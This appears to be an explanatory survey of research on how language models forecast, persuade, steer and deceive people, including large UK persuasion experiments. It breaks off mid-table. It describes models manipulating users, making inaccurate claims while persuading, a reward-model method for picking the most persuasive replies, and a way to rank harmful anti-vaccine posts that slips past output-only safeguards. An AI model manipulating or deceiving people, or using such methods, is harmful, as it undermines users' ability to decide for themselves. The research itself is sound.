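# Persuasion, steering and deception by generative AI: what the studies show

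## What persuasion, steering and deception mean, and how they are measured

Large language models are computer programs that write text in reply to text. People consult them about politics, money, health and what to buy, and the replies can change what people believe, choose or do. Researchers have spent several years trying to measure how much, mostly through experiments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in building a model. In pre-training, developers feed an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, and adjust the numbers until the network is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a scam email equally well and has no consistent style of its own. In post-training, developers give it one by showing it examples of good replies, then letting it produce many replies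 and reinforcing the ones that score high. The scores often come from people who pick the reply they prefer, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict those preferences. People sometimes prefer a reply because it is right and sometimes because it flatters them, and the report warns that this kind of training may reward a model for manipulating its users.

The question drew wide attention in October 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general ...". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post. If he was right, AI could talk people into things while it was still worse than they were at much else.

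### Four abilities

Discussions of this subject tend to lump four abilities together. Forecasting is predicting what people will do. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, by fair or unfair means. Steering is influencing which option a person picks, often without saying so. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in a way that serves a goal.

Predicting what people will do, persuading them, steering their choices and deceiving them are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at the rest. A model that predicts to within a percentage point how many people will refuse a vaccine may be unable to write a sentence that changes any of their minds. Researchers test such a forecast by comparing it with what people did, so nobody needs to have talked to the model. A model might also change opinions with arguments that work on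 nearly everyone, yet be very poor at predicting what any one person will do. Steering can change a choice without changing an opinion. For example, a shopper who takes the first of five kettles on a list may think the same about kettles as she did before. A model can also persuade people using only true statements, or give them a false belief that doesn't affect what they do.

Experiments that instruct a model to mislead people show how well it can mislead, but very little about how often it would mislead ordinary customers unasked. It also matters whether a study measures attempts or success, because Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether they worked.

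### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Writers disagree about how much the word "persuasion" covers. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits it to giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses it for nearly any directed social influence, including deception. The broader definition suits the experiments better, because an experimenter who sees a rating go from 50 to 60 often does not know what kind of influence changed it.

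*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation within the wide sense of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues later based their tests on this distinction. The paper considers text that is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Such text is rationally persuasive if it works by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves and decide well. A model that explains to a smoker what smoking does to the lungs is persuading him rationally. If it writes that his children will stop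 loving him unless he quits tonight, it is manipulating him, even though quitting would do him good.

On this account, manipulation wrongs a person through the process of influence, whatever the outcome. Rational persuasion does not wrong the person in this way, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is convinced by good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing about the child's allergy.

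El-Sayed and colleagues' definition concerns the text and its likely effect, not intent. Some of the philosophical accounts they draw on require the manipulator to act intentionally and covertly. Leaving out intent lets the definition apply to a computer program. Whether manipulation must be covert is harder to settle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. A guilt trip might not fit that description, since the target often sees what is going on and gives in anyway. It would fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition if it bypassed the person's judgement. They concede that their own distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the research on exercise while shaming the client's body.

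### Nudges and steering

Influence does not require argument. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not.

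The order of options in a conversation can also influence a choice. A model that recommends three hotels has to put one first, so some influence of this kind is unavoidable. El-Sayed and colleagues list several techniques that go further, including anchoring, where an opening figure pulls later judgements towards it, and decoys, where a third option is included only to make one of the other two look good. Steering covers all of these, and a nudge is a mild form of it. A model that puts the cancellation terms after four paragraphs praising the hotel's pool is still steering, but the customer can no longer easily avoid the influence. If the model says that a rival hotel is full when it has rooms, it is deceiving the customer.

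### Deception without intent

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing the user or imitating human text. The word "systematic" excludes occasional errors. The traditional definition of lying requires a speaker who believes that a statement is false and intends the listener to believe it. Park and colleagues avoided that requirement because it is controversial whether language models believe or intend anything. They argue that, for risk, it matters whether a system shows a regular pattern of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. This argument still applies if a model is merely playing a role, because the role itself may be deceptive.

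Park and colleagues' definition is so broad that it counts a model as deceptive when it repeats a common misconception from its training text, which many people would call a mistake. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls (2025)*, a later survey, uses a narrower definition, which requires the false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system itself. Read literally, that leaves out a shop's chatbot that misleads customers for the shop's profit, which users of such chatbots would want to include. Altman also worries about unintended influence, and in October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he explained why accidental persuasion by AI concerned him more than an intentional takeover.

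Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. A saver might ask a model about an investment fund and get six true, favourable statements, with no mention that the annual fee is twice the usual. The reply consists of relevant facts, which sounds like rational persuasion, but El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways to tamper with a choice. For Park and colleagues, whether it is deception would depend on whether savers regularly come away believing that the fund is cheap, and whether that pattern serves some end other than the truth, such as sales. If the reply were labelled "advertisement", most readers would look for the catch themselves, so the same text could be advocacy with the label and deception without it. Fact-checking each statement would not detect the difference, because all six are true in both cases.

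### From ratings to an effect

Suppose residents of a town chat with a model that argues for closing the centre to cars, and they support the closure more afterwards. The increase may be due to the model, that week's news, or having answered the same question twice.

Experimenters randomly assign people either to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which gets no persuasion and may instead chat with the model about an unrelated topic, such as houseplants. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including those the study didn't measure. Both groups are also exposed to that week's news. Any difference between them at the end is therefore the effect of the persuasive conversation, apart from chance variation.

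Here are ten invented residents, who rate their support for the closure from 0 to 100.

| Resident | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Persuasive chat | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| B | Persuasive chat | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| C | Persuasive chat | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| D | Persuasive chat | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| E | Persuasive chat | 65 | 75 | +10 |
| F | Control | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| G | Control | 60 | 60 | 0 |
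| H | Control | 45 | 50 | +5 |
| I | Control | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| J | Control | 35 | 38 | +3 |

The average in the persuasive group goes from 50 to 60. In the control group it goes from 50 to 52, and those 2 points are the best estimate of the change that would have happened anyway. The effect is 60 − 52 = 8 percentage points. The average could have moved without anyone in the table changing sides, so this does not mean that 8 percent of people did.

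Percentage points can also measure effects on yes-or-no outcomes. If 20 percent of the control group sign a petition and 28 percent of the group exposed to persuasion do, the effect is again 8 percentage points. The same result can be reported as a 40 percent increase in the signing rate, which sounds much larger.

Ten people are far too few to measure the effect precisely, and a confidence interval shows how imprecise the estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repeats of the experiment. Based on the "after" ratings alone, the interval around the 8-point estimate runs from about −18 to 34, so the chat might have had no effect or backfired. With 500 people in each group and the same scatter of ratings, it would run from about 5.8 to 10.2. Adjusting for the "before" ratings, which show that D was keen on the idea from the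 start, narrows the interval in this table to between 3 and 13. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a model's lead over professional fundraisers as 14.7 percentage points, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, well above zero. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for an unrepresentative sample or a badly worded question.

Researchers who run many comparisons can get a statistically significant result by chance. If they run twenty where no real effect exists, on average one will pass the usual 5% threshold. To preregister a study, researchers file a dated plan before they collect the data, stating which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. Readers can then check whether the headline result is the one the researchers set out to test.

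Percentage points are no use for comparing a 0–100 rating with a seven-step one. For that, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. In the control group's final ratings it is 18.4, so the effect is 8 / 18.4 = 0.43 standard deviations. By a convention that *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine in Hong Kong* uses, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. It pays to check the divisor. The changes in the table vary much less than the ratings do. In the control group their standard deviation is only about 2.4, and anyone who divided by that figure would report an effect of 3.3 for the same eight points. (The invented residents are unusually steady people, so real data would show a smaller gap.)

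### Attitudes, intentions and actions

All of this concerns a stated attitude, which is the number someone gives when asked what they think. A stated attitude differs from a stated intention, such as "I will sign the petition", and from an observed action, such as signing it.

The three are only loosely related. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring that figure shows that about 17 percent of the variation in behaviour goes along with intention. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* cites reviews that put the share at 18 to 23 percent across many kinds of behaviour. Because these figures are correlations, they don't show how much behaviour changes when persuasion changes an intention. In experiments that tested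 this, medium-to-large changes in intention produced only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

With conversational AI the link may be weaker still. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no evidence that the approaches that changed attitudes most also changed actions most. This is plausible because a resident who already rates the car ban at 95 has almost no room to move up the scale but may never have signed anything in support, while one who goes from 20 to 35 has moved a long way and still opposes the ban. Actions also differ from one another. Signing a petition takes half a minute, so an experiment that counts signatures is weak evidence about whether the same conversation would get anyone vaccinated.

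## Comparing model forecasts with what people did

To test a model's forecasts, a researcher picks some human behaviour, such as survey answers or choices between gambles, and makes sure the outcome was not in the model's training text. She describes the situation to the model, records its forecast and compares that with what people did. She also needs a rival forecast to judge the model's score against, since 70 percent accuracy is good if experts reach 55 percent but poor if a one-line formula reaches 80.

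It is hard to ensure that an outcome is new to the model, because developers train models on a large part of the internet. An accurate "forecast" of a famous experiment may just be recall. Some researchers avoid this problem by using results that haven't been published yet. Others leave some participants' data out of the training and test the model on it. This second check is weaker because it shows only that the model can predict how new people respond in an experiment already in its training data.

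### Forecasting the results of experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and yielded 469 effects. The study tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

According to Bickley, an economist at the Australian university QUT, the researchers gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the experimental message and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how those people would answer. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as an experimenter does with real ones, rather than asking GPT-4 how large each effect would be.

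These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. *AI Forecasting*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues on a slightly different set of 476 effects, reports a correlation of 0.85, which means the forecasts accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in the real effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are harder to match than one person's because averaging many people's guesses cancels out much of their individual error. According to Bickley, combining GPT-4's forecasts with the human ones worked better than using either alone, so the model and the people must have made partly different mistakes.

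Many of the studies were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high for those studies (0.90 in the working paper), so GPT-4's recall of its training data does not explain the result.

Forecasts can correlate highly with real results and still be badly wrong about the size of the effects. If four messages move opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and a model forecasts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every forecast is double the true value. GPT-4 made roughly this kind of error, systematically overestimating the effects, by a factor of about two in Bickley's account. Such forecasts are good enough for choosing between messages, because the order is still right, but not for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost. Halving every forecast would help, but you need real results to know that two is the right divisor, and it may not be right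 for the next kind of experiment.

The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments side by side. The archive had 606 effects, or about 40 per megastudy. GPT-4 was still comparable to pooled expert forecasters. The correlations were probably lower because the first archive mixes experiments on very different subjects, and a forecaster can do well there by telling the ones with big effects from the ones with small effects. The treatments in a megastudy can be as alike as forty wordings of the same vaccination reminder. Anyone using a model to pick the best message also has to compare similar treatments, so the lower correlations are the better guide to how much the model would help.

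Accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, though Bickley notes that it was somewhat better for white and Republican samples. The first archive also consists entirely of American survey experiments, which are a very favourable setting for a model trained on English text.

Some companies already offer simulated respondents as a replacement for real ones in polling and market research. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that this practice "can sometimes approximate human behavior but is unreliable". This is consistent with the correlation of 0.85 that Ashokkumar and colleagues reported, because predictions that correlate well over hundreds of effects can still be badly wrong about the one effect a client has paid to learn about.

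### Group averages and individual people

Everything so far concerns averages, and a model can forecast an average well while forecasting individuals very badly. Suppose a clinic invites ten patients for a flu jab and a model forecasts who will come.

| Patient | Forecast | What happened | Forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Comes | Came | Yes |
| B | Comes | Came | Yes |
| C | Comes | Came | Yes |
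| D | Comes | Stayed away | No |
| E | Comes | Stayed away | No |
| F | Comes | Stayed away | No |
| G | Stays away | Came | No |
| H | Stays away | Came | No |
| I | Stays away | Came | No |
| J | Stays away | Stayed away | Yes |

The model correctly forecast that six of the ten patients would come, but it was right about only four of the ten individually. It wrongly expected three patients to come and three others to stay away, and these errors cancelled out in the total. Predicting that every patient would come would have been right for six of them.

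A model can forecast many groups accurately and still often be wrong about individuals. Suppose it forecasts that 30, 45 and 70 percent of patients will come at three clinics of equal size, and the real figures are 32, 48 and 71. The correlation is above 0.99. Someone using these forecasts to bet on single patients would bet on "stays away" at the first two clinics and "comes" at the third, and would win 68, 52 and 71 percent of the bets, or about 64 percent overall. Tossing a coin would win 50 percent. To do much better, the model would need information about each patient that bears on the decision.

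Accuracy about groups can look like insight into individuals. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as household income and age at death. When GPT-5.4 and two people chose between the same two stories, GPT-5.4's choice predicted one person's choice better than the other person's choice did.

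A model can match a person's choice more often than another person does without knowing anything about that individual, so this result doesn't by itself show that the model understands people better than they understand each other. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first life and 30 percent the second. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A forecaster who always names the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time. If the forecaster gets the majority wrong in a tenth of such pairs of lives, they still agree 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

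GPT-5.4 seems to have forecast about that well. After allowing for inconsistent answers and real differences in taste, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. They state that revealing the preferences of specific individuals is a stronger test, and that their study can't establish whether the model can do this.

The researchers also tested a harder task than picking the winner: predicting how much income people would trade for other things in life. GPT-5.4's valuations of a longer life and less hardship at work were within 50 percent of the human ones. That is impressive because nobody had published the human valuations when the researchers ran the model, but the margin is wide. If people would give up $10,000 a year for something, forecasts of $5,000 and $15,000 would both pass. The researchers dropped nearly 700 of the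 3,746 completed surveys, mostly because people had rushed, but about 15 percent of the dropped surveys came from respondents who failed a check for AI use. Without such checks, a study like this could end up measuring how well one model predicts another.

### Predicting choices from earlier choices

A model has more information for predicting a person's choice if it can see what that person chose before. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur on this principle. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. Centaur was trained to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done up to that point.

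Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama did for participants whose data the researchers had held back. In almost every experiment, it also beat the mathematical models that psychologists had designed for that task. It still did well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story, and on some kinds of task absent from its training.

Centaur predicts one step at a time, though, and after each step it is given what the person actually did, which keeps errors from accumulating. When Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur generate whole sequences of behaviour by itself, the results diverged systematically from human data. Predicting someone's thirtieth choice from the first twenty-nine is much easier than predicting how a stranger will behave from the start, and most people who use a chatbot are strangers to it.

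### Do models expect people to be too rational?

A good forecaster also has to anticipate people's mistakes. Pilli and Nallur (2026) had people make a series of choices in conversation with a chatbot, and asked models to predict those choices. The participants showed two well-known biases: the framing effect, where people choose differently depending on whether the same outcome is presented as a gain or a loss, and a preference for leaving things as they are. The models' predictions reproduced both biases, but their accuracy on individual decisions was mixed.

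Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, got a less favourable result with gambles. Suppose someone can choose between $5 for certain and a 60 percent chance of $10. An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the gamble is worth $6 and the certain option $5. Someone who maximises expected value would take the gamble, but plenty of people would take the $5.

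Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems of this type from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people, and asked five models to predict the choices. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rule of maximising expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its forecasts correlated at 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices, so it was mostly predicting what someone who followed the rule would choose.

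Skipping the step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. The forecasts then followed neither people's choices nor the rule very closely, and in some cases GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts appeared not to depend on the probabilities at all. Reasoning raised that model's correlation with human choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. Both could rise because the model gave the same firm answer every time when it reasoned, whereas people split. If 60 percent of people choose the gamble, a forecast of 100 percent gets the majority choice right but is off by 40 percentage points.

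(Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. Those forecasts were less rational, and closer to what the humans did.)

The same tendency shows up in strategic games. ARY News' *AI models think humans are smarter than they actually are, study finds* reports that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played a number-guessing game in an experiment. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to half the average wins. If the others pick at random, they will average about 50, so the best guess is 25. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 12.5, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, the guesses shrink to 0. Real players usually stop after a step or two, so someone who overrates them guesses too low and loses. Both models tended to overrate them. The researchers told PsyPost, in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, that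 they chose this game because decades of results from human players were available for comparison.

Textbooks and popular books often describe the framing effect, but they don't list how people answer ten thousand arbitrary gambles. This could plausibly explain why models reproduce the framing effect but misjudge gambles. Liu and colleagues suggest another cause: editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from books and articles before a model trains on them.

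Either way, the fault seems to lie in what models learn from ordinary text, and training on people's real choices can correct it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model fine-tuned on this same collection of gambles predicted people about as well as a purpose-built model did. Centaur uses the same approach on a much larger scale. The models in these two studies of rationality are old now, but newer ones may still have the problem, because the more capable models that Liu and colleagues tested generally followed the rational rule more closely.

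Like the models, people tend to assume, mistakenly, that others have chosen sensibly, so both draw similar conclusions from a person's choices. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed the models somebody's choice among sets of objects and asked what that person must like. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that human participants drew from the same choices. A chatbot's account of why a customer bought something may therefore seem perceptive without being true, and having people rate how human a model's judgements seem will not catch the error.

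### Reading a person in conversation

A conversation can reveal things that a list of demographic facts does not. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of research by a team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body. The research consists of dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants.

In December 2026 AISI reported on a guessing game that compared humans with 35 models over 5,060 conversations. Humans guessed correctly 53 percent of the time, the best standard model about 57 percent, and an open model that AISI had fine-tuned up to 74 percent.

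The standard model's lead over humans is small and probably slightly overstated, because luck is likely to have contributed to the highest of 35 scores. By December 2026 models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so a score of 57 percent suggests that general ability does not automatically bring much skill at reading people.

The 74 percent matters more because it means that the conversations contained clues that both humans and standard models missed, and that further training taught a model to find them. A standard model's score is therefore a poor guide to what a company could achieve if it had the data to train one for the purpose. But the fine-tuned model was still wrong at least a quarter of the time, and what it learned may be specific to the game, since a customer talking to a bank's chatbot reveals different things.

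A year earlier, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI's Anna Gausen had made the stronger claim that AI systems are "superhuman" at extracting secret information from users. Her evidence came from games of deception with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to keep the information secret if they were talking to an AI. However, extracting a secret depends on getting people to talk, and a model can be very good at that without being good at inferring what they leave unsaid.

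AISI has also studied whether models can predict people's goals and intentions. This is closer to what a persuader wants to know, because a person's goals indicate which reasons will persuade them. A customer who hopes to retire at 55 and one who worries about her children's rent may ask about the same savings account for different reasons. But intentions are only loosely linked to actions, which limits how useful such predictions are. If, for simplicity, we assume that half of all people intend to exercise and half actually do, the 0.41 correlation for exercise mentioned earlier means that a model that identified every intention correctly would predict the behaviour correctly about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the remaining error arises because people change their minds or fail to follow through.

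### From a forecast to influence

Knowing exactly what someone will do is not enough to know how to change it. Suppose a clinic can send one reminder. A model correctly forecasts that Ann has a 95 percent chance of coming for her jab and Ben a 40 percent chance. A reminder would make no difference to Ann but would raise Ben's chance to 60 percent, so it is only worth sending to Ben, even though Ann is more likely to come. To work that out, the clinic needs to compare two forecasts for each person, one with the reminder and one without.

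GPT-4's forecasts of experiments do supply such differences, but only for groups. For one person, nobody can even check the answer afterwards. Ben either gets the reminder or he doesn't, so nobody ever sees what he would have done in the other case. Researchers can estimate the effect on people who resemble Ben, or send him reminders in some years and not in others, but they cannot mark a forecast of the effect on Ben in the way that they can mark a forecast of his next gamble. This makes it hard to train a model to predict individual effects, and hard to verify a vendor's claim that it has one. (Whether knowing about a person makes a message more persuasive in practice is a separate matter, for experiments on personalisation.)

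Group forecasts may be enough for choosing among existing messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley concludes that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages could still help someone pick the most damaging ones that already exist. Safeguards that check only what a model writes would miss this, since the output is just a ranking.

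Suppose a campaign uses forecasts to choose among forty messages whose true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best message will typically be about 2.2 points better than the average one. Picking the message with the highest forecast captures a share of that gain equal to the correlation between forecasts and true effects. The campaign would gain about 1.8 points with a correlation of 0.85, and about 0.9 points with a correlation of 0.4. Even forecasts with the lower correlation are therefore useful to a campaign that reaches millions of people, though they would barely help someone trying to persuade one particular person.

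Someone must then deliver the message, and the person has to read it without being put off. None of the forecasting studies measures this, because in most of them the people never interacted with the model. Persuasion is in one way easier for a model in a live conversation. It can make an argument, see how the person replies and try another if the first doesn't work, so a wrong forecast may waste no more than one message.

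## Experiments on how far a conversation moves opinions

The main evidence on how far a conversation with a model moves people's opinions comes from three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published them in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Most then had a typed conversation with one of 19 models, which argued for a position the researchers had assigned, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The researchers assigned 707 positions in total, some left-leaning and some right-leaning.

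Across all the set-ups the researchers tried, a conversation raised agreement by an average of 9.4 percentage points relative to the control group. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 15.2 points.

Participants were paid once they completed two turns and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven turns, or about nine minutes, which suggests the conversations held their interest. They were people who take online surveys for money, not a representative sample. Weighting the results to match the country's mix of age, sex and education made little difference. But weighting can't correct for everyone in the study having agreed to talk to a model, and the researchers say it is unclear how far people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey.

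### Conversation, static messages and the month after

Some participants read a 200-word message that a model had written, instead of talking to the model. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversation with the same models added another 2.9 and 3.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues give these advantages as 41 and 52 percent. (2.94 is 48 percent of 6.1, so the first percentage presumably rests on a slightly different baseline.)

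Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their study was smaller, though, and a three-point difference is easy to miss in a small study. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 700 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

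The advantage of conversation may come from the extra text rather than the back-and-forth itself. A model that replies seven times writes far more than 200 words and makes more claims. A longer static message might have narrowed the gap, but the experiment can't show by how much.

One month later, the researchers asked participants from the first experiment for their opinions again. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If the immediate effect was nine points, that leaves between three and four points, which is a lot for a nine-minute chat.

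### Scale and post-training

Models might become more persuasive if developers make them larger or train them differently after pre-training. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate in commercial models, because a company that releases a larger model has usually changed the post-training too.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. Among these models, persuasion increased with scale, but with diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in pre-training computation added about 1.8 points of persuasion. The largest model had used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest, which corresponds to a difference of almost seven points.

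The researchers found no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved opinion by 3.5 points more, although the two are thought to be the same size. It also moved opinion more than GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1 points), which are probably much larger.

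Extrapolating from the trend across all models, the researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.2 points, slightly less than OpenAI gained between two versions of GPT-4o. The comparison shows that post-training can matter a great deal. But OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, and the comparison doesn't identify which part of post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive or whether OpenAI knew of the effect.

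### Training a model to choose persuasive replies

The researchers also post-trained models for persuasion deliberately. Their more successful method was persuasion reward modelling, which works in four steps.

1. Collect conversations. The researchers had 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, with each person's opinion before and after.
2. Train a scorer. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict how far the person's opinion would move.
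3. Generate several replies. Each time it was the model's turn, it wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment.
4. Send the one with the highest score. The person saw only that reply, answered it, and the process began again.

Suppose a shopkeeper tells the model that closing the town centre to cars will ruin her deliveries. One candidate reply sympathises, a second explains that vans could still come before ten in the morning, and a third tells her that she is exaggerating. If the scorer predicts that these replies would change her opinion by 5, 8 and 1 points, she gets the one about the vans. The scorer only selects among the replies and does not train the model that writes them.

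Using a scorer to choose the best of 12 replies raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models, one small and one large, by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. For models that companies had already post-trained, the average gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models write more consistent replies, which gives the scorer less variation to choose from. That would limit the gain, because the best of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. When the standard deviation is small, even a perfect scorer adds little.

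The other method was to fine-tune the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that a conversation can change someone's opinion a lot because that person is easy to persuade, which gives a model nothing to copy.

The reward model raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. This conclusion is a bit hasty, because Hackenburg and colleagues report in their methods that they trained the reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a much larger commercial model was selecting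 what the laptop model said. Anyone copying the method would need their own reward model and tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions they had measured. A company or a government could do this, but it would take substantial work.

### Facts, and how many of them

Changing a model's instructions takes far fewer resources. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques studied in human persuaders, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's own moral values, or drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing.

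The best prompt told the model to present lots of facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which is 27 percent more. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Appealing to moral values and drawing people out both did worse than the basic prompt. These techniques may still work for humans, since people may not want a chatbot's sympathy. (Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average.)

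The researchers then measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all the set-ups, information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect that the set-ups could explain.

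This is good evidence that facts matter, but it doesn't prove that adding a claim adds 0.3 points, because the researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change the length and tone of the replies, which could explain part of the effect. With only eight prompts, the correlation between claims and persuasion was also very uncertain, with an estimate of 0.77 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

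### Why the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate

The models made 466,769 checkable claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims above 50.

The more persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. With the other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed. Conversations with this combination contained 22.5 claims on average, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent in the average set-up.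 That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

These results don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones, because they could also occur if both kinds persuaded equally well. Suppose every claim, true or false, moves a listener by 0.3 points. One model makes 6 claims, of which 5 are true, and moves her by 1.8 points. Another makes 20 claims, of which 14 are true, and moves her by 6 points. The second model is more persuasive and less accurate, but it would move her just as far if its six false claims were replaced with true ones.

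*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, where several of the researchers work, suggests as an explanation that a model required to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

Four of the comparisons help to separate the two explanations. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that are accurate |
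|---|---|---|
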